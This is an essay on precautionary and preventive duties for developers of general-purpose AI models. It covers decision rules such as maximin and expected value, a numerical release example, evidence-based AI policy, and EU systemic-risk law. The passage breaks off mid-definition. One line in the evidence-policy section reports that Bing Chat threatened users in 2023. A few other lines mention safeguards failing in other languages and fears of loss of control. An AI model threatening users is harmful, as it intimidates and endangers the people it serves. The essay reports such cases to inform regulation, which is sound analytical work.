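# Precautionary and preventive duties for systemic risks from AI

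## What do precaution, prevention and systemic risk mean?

The precautionary principle is the idea that people may, or even must, act against a serious possible harm before science has established that it will happen. Environmental lawyers developed the principle from the 1970s onwards, mostly for pollutants and chemicals. Developers of the most capable AI models now face a similar problem. They decide several times a year whether to release a new model, and nobody has a reliable probability for the gravest harms that people fear from these models. A precautionary duty would require developers to act against such harms anyway, for instance by running more tests or delaying the release. How much a law can fairly require depends on what the developer knows, or could find out, about the harm.

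### How a model reaches its users

A general-purpose AI model is a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Its developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and trains it on huge amounts of text, code and images, adjusting the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training on worked examples, people's ratings and tasks that a computer can mark teaches the network to follow instructions. Engineers don't program the resulting abilities individually, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. Staff and outside specialists give it standard exams, try to get dangerous help from it and attack its safeguards. The developer may then release the model in its own app, sell other firms access over the internet, or publish the trained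 numbers (the "weights") for anyone to download, after which it cannot withdraw them. Firms that use the model add their own instructions and data, connect it to tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and sell the result as a tutor, a claims handler or a programmer's assistant.

Nobody can list all the uses of an AI model in advance, because it takes instructions in ordinary language and anything a person can ask for is a potential use. Testers can try only a small sample of these uses, whereas a drug company's trials test a drug against the named conditions it seeks a licence to treat. After release, outside firms attach new tools to the model, some firms retrain its weights, and users find phrasings that bring out abilities the developer's tests missed. A year later, the system people use may be very different from the one the developer tested, even if the weights are the same.

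### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Later writers added a third state, ignorance. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, give the usual definitions. Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

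An AI developer faces all three. Suppose it puts 100,000 routine tax questions to its model and finds a wrong figure in 300 of the answers. The chance of a wrong figure is a risk in Knight's sense, because the developer can estimate it at 0.3 per cent, and that estimate holds as long as real customers ask questions like the test questions. The possibility that a person without scientific training could use the model to make a biological weapon is an uncertainty. Experts can describe this outcome in detail, but they have no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and they can test only harmless fragments of the process.

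No example of ignorance can be complete, because anyone who can describe a danger is no longer ignorant of it. In a developer's register of dangers, ignorance concerns the entries that nobody has thought to add. One could be a harm that investigators trace, years later, to an interaction between models and users that no researcher had described at the time of release. Rippe and Willemsen (2018), in *The Idea of Precaution*, an ethical study of new biotechnologies, hold that a mere hunch is enough to turn ignorance into uncertainty.

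Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into wide use as refrigerants in the 1930s. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's 2001 review of a century of hazards, classes their effect on the ozone layer as a matter of ignorance until 1974, when scientists suggested that the gases could destroy ozone. Some countries began to restrict CFCs in 1977, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out ozone-depleting substances. The review also dates its other examples, which is sensible because knowledge of a hazard changes over time. A fair judgement of an AI developer likewise starts from what people could know on the day the model was released.

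People may agree on what will happen and how likely it is, and still disagree about how bad it is. The policy scholar Andrew Stirling calls this ambiguity, and Bourguignon's (2015) briefing for the European Parliament, *The precautionary principle*, places it alongside risk, uncertainty and ignorance. For example, people may disagree about whether it is harmful for a chatbot to gently steer its users towards moderate political opinions, and measuring the steering more exactly would not settle the disagreement.

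The other complication is an objection to the whole scheme, which *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises. The philosopher Dominic Roser argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty is irrelevant in practice, because people almost always have some probability in mind and should use it if it is the best available, even if it is poorly supported. He keeps the precautionary intuitions but denies that they depend on the absence of probabilities. His argument seems right for private decisions, since a developer's staff can put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and plan accordingly. But a duty also has to work between parties who distrust each other, and a regulator can check an error rate from 100,000 trials in a way that it cannot check a guess by five experts. So the distinction still matters, though more as a difference in the quality of the evidence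 than as a difference between having a number and having none. Rippe and Willemsen already treat it as a matter of degree. They note that avalanche forecasters can say "high" or "low" without an exact figure, but that nobody can responsibly say even that much about a nuclear waste store that has to last for ages.

### Known danger and suspected danger

Prevention means acting against a harm whose cause and likelihood people know reasonably well. Precaution means acting against a harm that they have reason to suspect but have not established. A developer practises prevention when it has measured how often its model repeats private addresses from the training data and installs a filter. It practises precaution when it withholds detailed virology answers because its model might help an attacker, without proof that the help would make a difference.

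Not everyone uses the terms this way. According to Rippe and Willemsen, specialists writing in French and Italian distinguish the two terms much as above, while German speakers use *Vorsorge* and *Prävention* almost interchangeably. The European Environment Agency uses "prevention" for risk, "precautionary prevention" for uncertainty, and "precaution" only for ignorance. Most legal texts use "precaution" for uncertainty too.

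Precaution still needs evidence. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *The precautionary principle and responsible risk management* (2007) made action depend on "reasonable, albeit incomplete, evidence" of considerable potential risks, and ruled out regulation where there is no evidence. The boundary between precaution and prevention can shift as evidence improves. If trials with volunteers showed how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, the virology restriction would either become ordinary prevention or the developer would no longer have a reason to keep it. But more research does not always increase certainty. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* reports Stirling's observation that new knowledge often casts doubt on what people thought they knew.

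### Four kinds of effect

Both knowledge and intention matter. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at reading and writing software. The model will have four kinds of effects.

1. **Intended effects.** Programmers find and repair faults in their code faster. The developer wants this and advertises it.
2. **Effects foreseen but not intended.** The skill that finds a fault for repair also finds it for an attacker. The developer saw this in its own tests, regrets it, and releases the model with safeguards.
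3. **Foreseeable effects that the developer overlooked.** The team tested the safeguards only in English. Criminals make the same requests in another language and get what they want. The possibility crossed nobody's mind, though a competent team making a reasonable effort would have thought of it.
4. **Unforeseeable effects.** Harm arrives by a route that no competent developer could have anticipated with the knowledge available at release.

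An overlooked effect and an unforeseeable one look the same from inside a company, because both surprise the staff. An effect was overlooked, rather than unforeseeable, if a competent developer could have anticipated it. The European Environment Agency found both kinds in its historical case studies. No one could have foreseen some of the harmful consequences, but in other cases officials and companies ignored warnings that the Agency calls "loud and late". The distinction will matter a great deal in any dispute, because a developer facing a claim has every reason to call the harm unforeseeable, while an injured person, with the benefit of hindsight, will find it obvious.

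A preventive duty can directly cover intended and foreseen effects, because a rule can specify the harm and require the developer to measure it, reduce it or withhold the model. (An intended effect can also be harmful, if the developer wants something that is bad for other people.) The duty can also directly cover overlooked effects by requiring the developer to look for them. For example, a regulator can require tests of a model's safeguards in every language in which the developer sells it, without knowing in advance that they fail in Portuguese.

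This stops working when effects are unforeseeable, because no instruction can specify the harm. Rippe and Willemsen conclude that there can be no duty of precaution where there is ignorance, because nobody can react to what has not occurred to them. The European Environment Agency drew nearly the opposite lesson from its cases and made responding to ignorance the first of its twelve recommendations. It proposed measures including long-term monitoring, the use of simple warning signs (if a chemical persists in nature, there is reason to suspect it before anyone knows what it does), and a preference for technologies that people can adapt or replace.

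The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rippe and Willemsen are right that a developer cannot owe anyone protection against a particular harm that nobody has conceived of. But a developer can know that new technologies generally have unexpected effects, and can prepare without knowing what those effects will be, by releasing the model to a few users first, watching what happens, and keeping the means to withdraw it. A duty to prepare in this way addresses unforeseeable effects only indirectly, by shortening the time between the first damage and the response, and it is not guaranteed to prevent the first damage.

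### Systemic risk

A systemic risk is a risk of harm that spreads from the people it first affects through a whole system or society. Financial supervisors use the term for the risk that one bank's collapse will cause the banks that lent to it to fail. Size alone does not make a risk systemic. A factory explosion may kill hundreds of people without disrupting the rest of the industry.

AI can cause systemic harm when many firms build on the same model. A single fault in the model then appears in all their products at once, and a customer who switches to a competitor may find the same fault there. Systemic harm can also accumulate from small effects. One slanted answer about an election does little, but the same slant in millions of conversations might shift what a population believes, even if no single user could point to an injury. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower legal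 definition than the plain meaning used here.

People also tend to know least about systemic risks. Estimating how often something happens takes repeated trials, and a society cannot run the same election or banking crisis a thousand times. Tests before release examine a model more or less alone, while the harm comes from widespread use and connections that exist only after release. This uncertainty lends some support to the European Environment Agency's advice against technological "monopolies", for which it cites asbestos and CFCs. When a whole economy relies on one material, an unexpected problem with that material affects the whole economy. The advice also applies to an economy that relies on two or three AI models, although a single developer can do little about how many competitors it has.

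### Where the precautionary principle comes from

The precautionary principle began as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle", which according to Bourguignon took shape while West Germany was preparing legislation on air pollution in the 1970s. Andrew Jordan and Timothy O'Riordan, in *The precautionary principle: a legal and policy history*, a chapter of a World Health Organization volume, describe how the government used it in the 1980s to justify vigorous policies on acid rain and North Sea pollution. In practice it meant cutting emissions at the source with the best available technology. This also offered some indirect protection against ignorance, because a factory that emits less of everything is safer against effects that nobody has identified. The principle was never precise. One German commentator counted at least eleven meanings, and officials generally weighed cost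 and feasibility alongside it. West Germany also pressed its neighbours to adopt similar standards, partly so that its own industry would not be at a disadvantage.

The idea then moved into international agreements. In 1987 the ministers responsible for the North Sea accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established" by clear evidence. Governments adopted the best-known version in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This wording is cautious, and other formulations require much more. Principle 15 removes one excuse for delay but does not require any particular measure. It covers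 only the environment, and it applies to states "according to their capabilities", not to companies.

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 brought the precautionary principle into EU law. The provision, now Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012), requires EU environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle and on the principle that "preventive action should be taken". The treaty thus treats precaution and prevention as separate principles, but it defines neither.

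Courts then extended precaution beyond the environment. In 1998, the EU's Court of Justice applied the principle to human health in cases about "mad cow disease" and its possible transmission to people. In 2000, the European Commission issued a Communication on how to use the principle. By 2002, an EU court was describing it as a general principle of EU law that requires authorities to put public health, safety and the environment before economic interests. Legislators also wrote it into EU rules on chemicals, pesticides and genetically modified organisms. In 2007, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe discussed it as a response to industrial and technological risks in general.

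It is less clear that the precautionary principle has spread to digital technology. Vargas and De Gregorio find that EU legislators have not formally invoked it in the digital laws of the past decade, partly because harms such as bias and misinformation are hard to measure scientifically. On its own this is a strange reason for leaving precaution aside, since the principle exists for harms that science has not yet established. Their other reason is better. Whether a system treats people unfairly is partly a question of values, which further experiments would not answer. In Stirling's terms, much of digital policy deals with ambiguity. That description fits bias better than it fits a biological weapon, which everyone agrees would be a catastrophe and whose likelihood is the only point in dispute. Vargas and De Gregorio do recognise elements of precaution in the AI Act, namely its bans on certain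 practices and its technical threshold for models with systemic risk. The threshold is precautionary in substance because a developer whose model exceeds it takes on extra duties before anyone has shown that the particular model is dangerous.

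## What does the precautionary principle tell a decision-maker to do?

If a model exceeds the AI Act's threshold, its developer must take extra steps. Nearly every precautionary rule has this form. The philosophers Per Sandin (1999) and Neil Manson (2002) compared formulations of the precautionary principle and found three shared parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists as harm, uncertainty and action. A usable rule therefore needs a damage threshold (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge threshold (how much evidence for it there must be) and a remedy (what to do when a case passes both).

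People who fill in these parts differently end up with very different rules. Here are two for AI:

- If a model could conceivably help someone kill thousands of people, nobody may release it.
- If two independent teams find that a model gives novices substantial help with a weapon, the developer must add safeguards before release.

The "conceivably" rule would stop nearly every capable model, while the two-team rule might stop none. So it means little to be for or against the precautionary principle until someone has filled in the parts. Holdway, in *Reducing Uncertainty*, complains that official texts often leave them vague. The Rio Declaration speaks of "serious or irreversible damage", but suppose a dam would kill a river's trout. Is that irreversible if engineers could later remove the dam and restock the river with a different kind of trout? (Publishing a model's weights is a clearer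 case.)

The economist Alan Randall treats the evidence, the threat and the remedy as matters of degree. His general version of the principle calls for a remedy more potent than R when there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T. He adds that weaker evidence is enough when the remedy will produce more evidence, which favours tests and trial periods over bans.

### Weak and strong versions

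Under weak versions of the principle, a decision-maker cannot use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the standard example. A government that follows it may still reject a measure as too expensive, and the text does not specify who has to produce the evidence.

One strong version of the principle is the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. Under the statement, people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, points out that the statement does not mention costs and is not limited to serious or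 irreversible harm. He also quotes a still stronger version from 2002, under which an activity must stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

Nobody could meet that standard. Suppose a developer makes 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from its model, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, 300 straight failures would happen only about one time in twenty, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,000 straight failures. No number of failed attempts can show that the rate is zero, and these figures also assume that real attackers will try the same sorts of things as the testers.

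When the burden of proof is reversed, the proponent has to show safety up to some stated threshold, whereas previously opponents had to show harm up to some threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that the proponent must prove absolute safety. The reversal matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If a regulator and a developer have the same ambiguous test results, the ordinary rule allows the release because the regulator has not shown harm, while the reversed rule delays it until the developer shows safety. The reversed rule is already normal for some products. According to Holdway, the European Commission's 2000 Communication endorsed it for drugs, food additives and pesticides.

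I think the best argument for reversing the burden of proof is the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri's point about incentives. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to look for problems, but requiring the maker to show safety gives it a reason to investigate. The argument is especially strong for AI, since the developer controls access to the unreleased model and has the staff to test it. Arcuri would have the two sides share the burden. Those who want a restriction must offer at least some evidence of a serious threat, so that they can't stop a release with speculation alone, and the maker must supply information about its product.

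### Planning for the worst case

A burden of proof determines who loses a dispute, but it does not rank the options. Several philosophers have proposed ranking them by maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin does not require probabilities, so it can be used under uncertainty.

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose option A pays either 7 or 6, and option B pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects A because its worst payment is 6, while B's is 5. But if each option has a 99 per cent chance of the higher payment, choosing A looks absurd, because A is worth 6.99 on average and B is worth 14.9.

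Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore restricted maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely shaky.
2. The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so far-fetched threats do not count.

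Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, where the premium is a small loss and the uninsured loss might be ruinous. People who fear mass-casualty attacks or loss of control over AI systems will say that an AI release meets his first and third conditions. They disagree with sceptics mainly about whether the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is also hard to meet. If the model would speed up medical research, for example, many people would care a great deal about losing that benefit.

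The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule recommends a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to avert a catastrophe, so agreement in that case doesn't help a decision-maker when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. I think Steel is right, and most real releases are these harder cases.

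Cautious people disagree about whether maximin is the cautious rule. Sven Ove Hansson (1997) imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink from the lake. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst case is −17 if managers add the chemical and −12 if they do nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret instead compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so minimax regret favours treating the lake. Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly precautionary answer. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

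### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to strong precaution. He takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. But regulation creates possible risks too, he argues, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Suppose a new model is very good at finding faults in software. Releasing it might help criminals attack hospitals, but withholding it might leave faults in hospital software that the model would have found before criminals did. Someone who applied the strong principle consistently could not support either choice.

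Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* reports that Sunstein suspects defenders of precaution miss this because of loss aversion, the tendency to hate losses more than one enjoys gains. In his view, they notice the harm that a technology might do and overlook the benefits that a restriction would prevent.

Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. Most formulations cover only severe threats, and in the historical cases the harms of acting and of not acting were rarely equal. This helps, but Steel shows that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's side effects are also bad enough and plausible enough to pass the higher threshold. He also rejects the reply that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, because a regulator that restricts a product is acting and so does any harm the restriction causes.

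Steel's own version of the principle is designed to avoid the contradiction. It has three elements:

- **A rule about rules.** Uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, so decision-makers should avoid methods that scientific uncertainty can paralyse.
- **The "tripod".** These are the adjustable conditions for harm and knowledge, and the recommended precaution.
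- **Proportionality.** The precaution has to pass a test of consistency, meaning that the same version of the principle must not also recommend against it. Among the precautions that pass, the decision-maker prefers the less costly.

In the hospital case, a regulator would first set a safety target, then look for the weakest evidence requirement that gives a consistent answer. Requiring only that "it is possible that many patients will die" is too weak, because both releasing and withholding the model meet that requirement, and so both would be ruled out. Perhaps only release meets the stronger requirement that "tests show a substantial increase in successful attacks". The rule would then support a precaution, and the least burdensome adequate one might be to give hospitals and software firms the model a few months before everyone else.

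This answers the charge of incoherence, but the principle still doesn't always tell a decision-maker what to do. Sometimes tests will show that the same model substantially helps both attackers and defenders. Steel concludes that the principle cannot justify a measure if no version of the principle can consistently recommend it. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a precautionary war. In such cases, people have to compare the two dangers in some other way, which is roughly what Sunstein wanted them to do.

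Sunstein adds that weak versions of the principle are trivial, because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. Steel disagrees, because his rule for choosing decision rules excludes any method that needs reliable probabilities, including standard cost-benefit analysis when those probabilities are unavailable. In many historical cases, people have also argued against regulation because the link to harm had not been conclusively proved.

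Martin Peterson (2006) objected more formally, arguing that every serious version of the precautionary principle is logically inconsistent with reasonable conditions of rational choice. One standard condition, continuity, illustrates how such a conflict arises. Roughly, continuity means that a big enough gain can compensate for a small enough increase in the chance of a disaster. Most of us accept this when we drive to see a friend. A precautionary rule that always prefers the option with the lower chance of catastrophe violates continuity, because it would reject a cure for a major disease if the cure raised the chance of a catastrophe by even one in a trillion.

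Randall replies that Peterson assumes decision-makers know too much. Peterson's decision-makers can list all the outcomes, rank them completely and say which are more likely than others. Ordinary risk management works well under those conditions, and the precautionary principle exists for cases where they don't hold. I think this refutes the claim that every version of the principle is incoherent. It does not defend a rule that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority even when people have rough odds, as AI developers sometimes do. Peterson himself accepts precaution in forming beliefs. He holds that decision-makers who face risk or uncertainty should seek beliefs that are likely to protect health, even if those beliefs are less likely to be true.

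### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has finished a model that may be safe or harmful. The developer can release it now, wait for a test and release it only if it passes, or never release it. The figures below are invented and include benefits and harms to everyone, in arbitrary units.

| Option | Model is safe | Model is harmful, test would catch it | Model is harmful, test would miss it |
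|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Wait for the test | +90 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the model is harmful. Releasing now is worth 100(1 − p) − 10,000p on average, or 100 − 10,100p. This is above zero if p is below about 0.99 per cent, in which case releasing now is better than never releasing.

If the test catches every harmful model, waiting is worth 90(1 − p), which beats releasing now once p exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Between the two thresholds, a developer who compares only "release" with "don't release" will correctly conclude that release is the better of the two, but will miss that waiting is better still. At p = 0.5 per cent, for example, releasing now is worth 49.5 on average and waiting is worth about 89.6.

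If the test catches only half of the harmful models, waiting is better than releasing when p is above about 0.2 per cent. More generally, the delay loses 10 if the model is safe, and the test prevents an expected loss of 10,000 times its catch rate if the model is harmful. If the catch rate is zero, waiting is pointless because the test prevents no loss.

| Harmful models the test catches | Best option on average | Maximin choice |
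|---|---|---|
| All | Release now if p is below 0.1%; otherwise wait | Wait or never release (a tie) |
| Half | Release now if p is below 0.2%; wait from there to about 1.8%; never release above that | Never release |
| None | Release now if p is below 0.99%; otherwise never release | Never release |

With the perfect test, waiting and never releasing both have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. An obvious tie-breaker is to compare their better outcomes, which favours waiting. With any imperfect test, waiting can end in −10,000, so maximin selects never releasing, even if the test catches 99.9 per cent of harmful models and p is one in a million. Some people will accept this because they think no benefit could outweigh the catastrophe. I find it hard to accept, since a developer would then gain nothing by improving a test unless the improvement made it perfect.

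A test can also reject safe models. If it rejects 10 per cent of them, the value of waiting when the model is safe falls from 90 to 81, and the threshold for a test that catches every harmful model rises from 0.1 to about 0.19 per cent.

The advantage of waiting is an example of what economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Developers who leave a forest standing can still clear it next year, but they can't undo the clearing. Arrow and Fisher showed that when one option is irreversible and the decision-maker is uncertain about the outcomes but might learn more later, the reversible option deserves extra weight, even if the decision-maker doesn't dislike risk. In the example with a perfect test, the chance to learn before committing is worth about 40 at p = 0.5 per cent, after subtracting the loss from delay.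 It is worth most, about 89, at p = 0.99 per cent, where releasing and never releasing are equally good and the developer would otherwise have no reason to prefer either.

The developer can use this without knowing the exact value of p. If its experts' guesses range from 0.5 to 20 per cent, they should still all favour waiting when the test is perfect. With the test that catches half, they should split, because the pessimists will want to cancel the release. The developer's stakes may also differ from society's. If it expects to bear only 100 of the 10,000 in damage, its own interest favours releasing until p reaches about 9 per cent, which is one reason to make the test a duty.

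The example leaves out at least one fact that matters a lot in practice: some information appears only after release. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that by then intervention may have become more costly or less effective. A developer can't get this information by waiting, but it can get some of it from a small, reversible release. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) mathematically models a regulator in this position. It finds a case for a hard limit on how widely people use the technology, which the regulator adjusts only as its own belief about safety changes.

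### The innovation principle

Critics of precaution have proposed an "innovation principle". In 2013 the European Risk Forum, an industry group, wrote to the presidents of three EU institutions asking them to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider a policy or regulatory decision. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, many policy documents refer to the innovation principle, but unlike the precautionary principle, it is not anchored in law.

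The innovation principle also comes in weak and strong versions. The weak version requires officials to count the benefits that would be lost under a restriction, while the strong version allows innovation by default. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes the choice as between a red light, where innovators need permission first, and a green light, where they may go ahead without it.

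The OECD uses an imaginary case to argue that regulators need not choose between banning a technology and approving it unconditionally. Suppose a regulator with modern scientific knowledge had to approve the first steam engine. The regulator could have foreseen global warming and banned the engine, which would have prevented immense harm but also the escape from mass poverty. The OECD suggests that the regulator could instead have allowed small pilots, or approved the engine subject to regular reviews. I find this persuasive, but steam power spread over decades, whereas a popular AI model can reach millions of users in weeks, so reviews of AI would have to be quick.

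Kaivanto shows that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible. He imagines a regulator that receives a noisy scientific result about a product and can make two mistakes, namely approving a harmful product or restricting a safe one. Let the strength of the evidence be the number of times likelier the result is if the product is harmful than if it is safe. The regulator does best on average if it restricts the product whenever

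strength of evidence > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of wrongful restriction / cost of wrongful approval).

Each cost is the extra loss from making the mistake rather than deciding correctly. In the release example, never releasing a safe model costs 100 and releasing a harmful one costs 10,000. If p is 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.09, so the regulator should block the release unless a safe model is at least eleven times as likely as a harmful one to produce the test result. If p is 0.1 per cent, the right-hand side is about 10, so the regulator should allow the release unless a harmful model is at least about ten times as likely as a safe one to produce the result. If scientists cannot distinguish safe from harmful models at all, the strength of evidence is always 1, and the regulator should restrict once p exceeds 0.99 per cent, as before.

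When wrongful approval would do vastly more harm than wrongful restriction, almost no result that current science could produce would justify approval, so the regulator should restrict without waiting for more research. Kaivanto identifies this with the weak precautionary principle. When wrongful restriction would do vastly more harm, the regulator should approve without waiting, which he identifies with the weak innovation principle. In cases between these two, it should wait and keep watching the research. The strong versions don't fit because their defenders treat some harms (or some lost innovation) as infinitely bad and refuse all trade-offs. The formula also addresses Sunstein's worry about the dangers of regulation itself, since it counts those dangers among the harms of restricting. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, whose replacements did much less damage to the ozone layer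 but had other drawbacks, including their effect on the climate.

Regulators in many countries run "sandboxes", in which firms try out products for a limited time under supervision. Kaivanto thinks that these can reconcile the two principles for specific applications of AI, but not for general-purpose models, because nobody can credibly estimate the losses from a mistaken decision about a product with so many uses. His formula is therefore less useful for these models than for the applications built on them, such as a medical scheduling tool.

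The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, rejects the precautionary approach altogether for generative models such as ChatGPT. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (AEI, 2024) argues that regulators derived their risk-management frameworks from the precautionary principle with an older kind of "big data" AI in mind, and that the frameworks suit generative models badly because these come from a different computing paradigm. AEI favors regulating specific applications case by case.

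This is sensible for many everyday harms. A bank can check how a model performs in loan decisions, and a financial supervisor can write rules for that. But a person who asks a general assistant for help with a virus isn't using an application that a regulator could have assessed beforehand. If the weights are public, there may not even be a company between that person and the model. Developers can't list and test every use, as AEI argues, which is a reason not to demand complete lists, but this doesn't rule out testing for a few catastrophic abilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position to AEI, arguing that governments have extended the international precautionary principle to dangerous technologies in general and that it is relevant to threats to human existence from AI.

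### Should lawmakers wait for evidence?

Much of the practical argument is about the knowledge threshold. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models. Several of the state's members of Congress opposed it in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that such models cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors proposed that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before pursuing "highly committal" policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their book *AI Snake Oil*, arguing that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

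Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. They give several reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Some harms are hard to measure. It is easier to train a model out of openly hostile remarks about a group than to detect subtler biases in its associations.
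- A good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.
- Technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers who produce the evidence.

They also set the 2024 letter next to a cancer doctor's testimony on tobacco from 1965 and a 1990 paper against climate action, and challenge readers to tell them apart. The resemblance is uncomfortable, and it shows how industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. But a bad argument about tobacco can be a good one about something else, so the comparison can't settle whether the letter was right about AI. (A claim that there is little evidence also goes out of date quickly when new models appear every few months.)

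Steel concludes that regulators more often err by delaying than by being too cautious, because the gains from delay often go to influential parties now, while the harms are uncertain or far away. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he reviewed well-known examples of supposedly excessive precaution and found that often there had been no regulation at all. Where there had been some, it was mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. I would put moderate weight on his conclusion, because the records include victims of asbestos but not people who would have benefited from a product that nobody developed.

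Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, govern what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model, commission an independent risk assessment or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They propose fifteen such measures. They also point out that without a duty to document dangers, companies have an incentive not to write them down, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

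The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors want a high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, but they too call for a registry and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues want process rules now and would leave heavier restrictions for later. Few people on either side should object to a registry of the largest models, which requires some paperwork from developers.

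Mandatory testing before release is harder to classify. It is a process rule in form, but a three-month test keeps a product off the market for three months. A developer whose rivals are not waiting may lose much more than the 10 in the example above. A sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that p exceeds 0.1 per cent before accepting that loss, but much of this evidence would have to come from the test.

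## Which AI risks do regulators treat as systemic?

A law that requires developers to test their models has to state which models and which dangers it covers. The EU does this with the term "systemic risk". Lawmakers took the term from banking, and its meaning has changed considerably.

### Banks and platforms

Financial economists developed the idea of systemic risk partly by studying the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures spread across the financial system. After the 2008 crisis, the EU defined the term in Article 2(c) of the regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the definition covers disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the EU's internal market and "the real economy".

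The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses the same term without defining it. Article 33 singles out platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which is about a tenth of the population. Article 34 then lists four kinds of systemic risk that these companies must assess, and Article 35 requires them to reduce what they find:

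- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, civic debate and public security
- harm to public health, to children and to people's physical and mental well-being, including gender-based violence

The risks on this list don't have to involve one failure causing another. A video app that keeps millions of teenagers awake harms each of them separately, but the DSA can still treat the harm as systemic because it is so widespread. Because the list is open, regulators can respond to new problems, but Hacker and colleagues note critics' worry that political pressure and bargaining with the platforms could also influence what counts as systemic.

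On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, because it can search the web to answer a question. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users for the search function, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. OpenAI therefore has to apply the DSA's concept of systemic risk to ChatGPT, and may also have to apply the AI Act's concept to the underlying model.

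### The AI Act's definition, phrase by phrase

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act has a definition. According to Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, a systemic risk is a risk that

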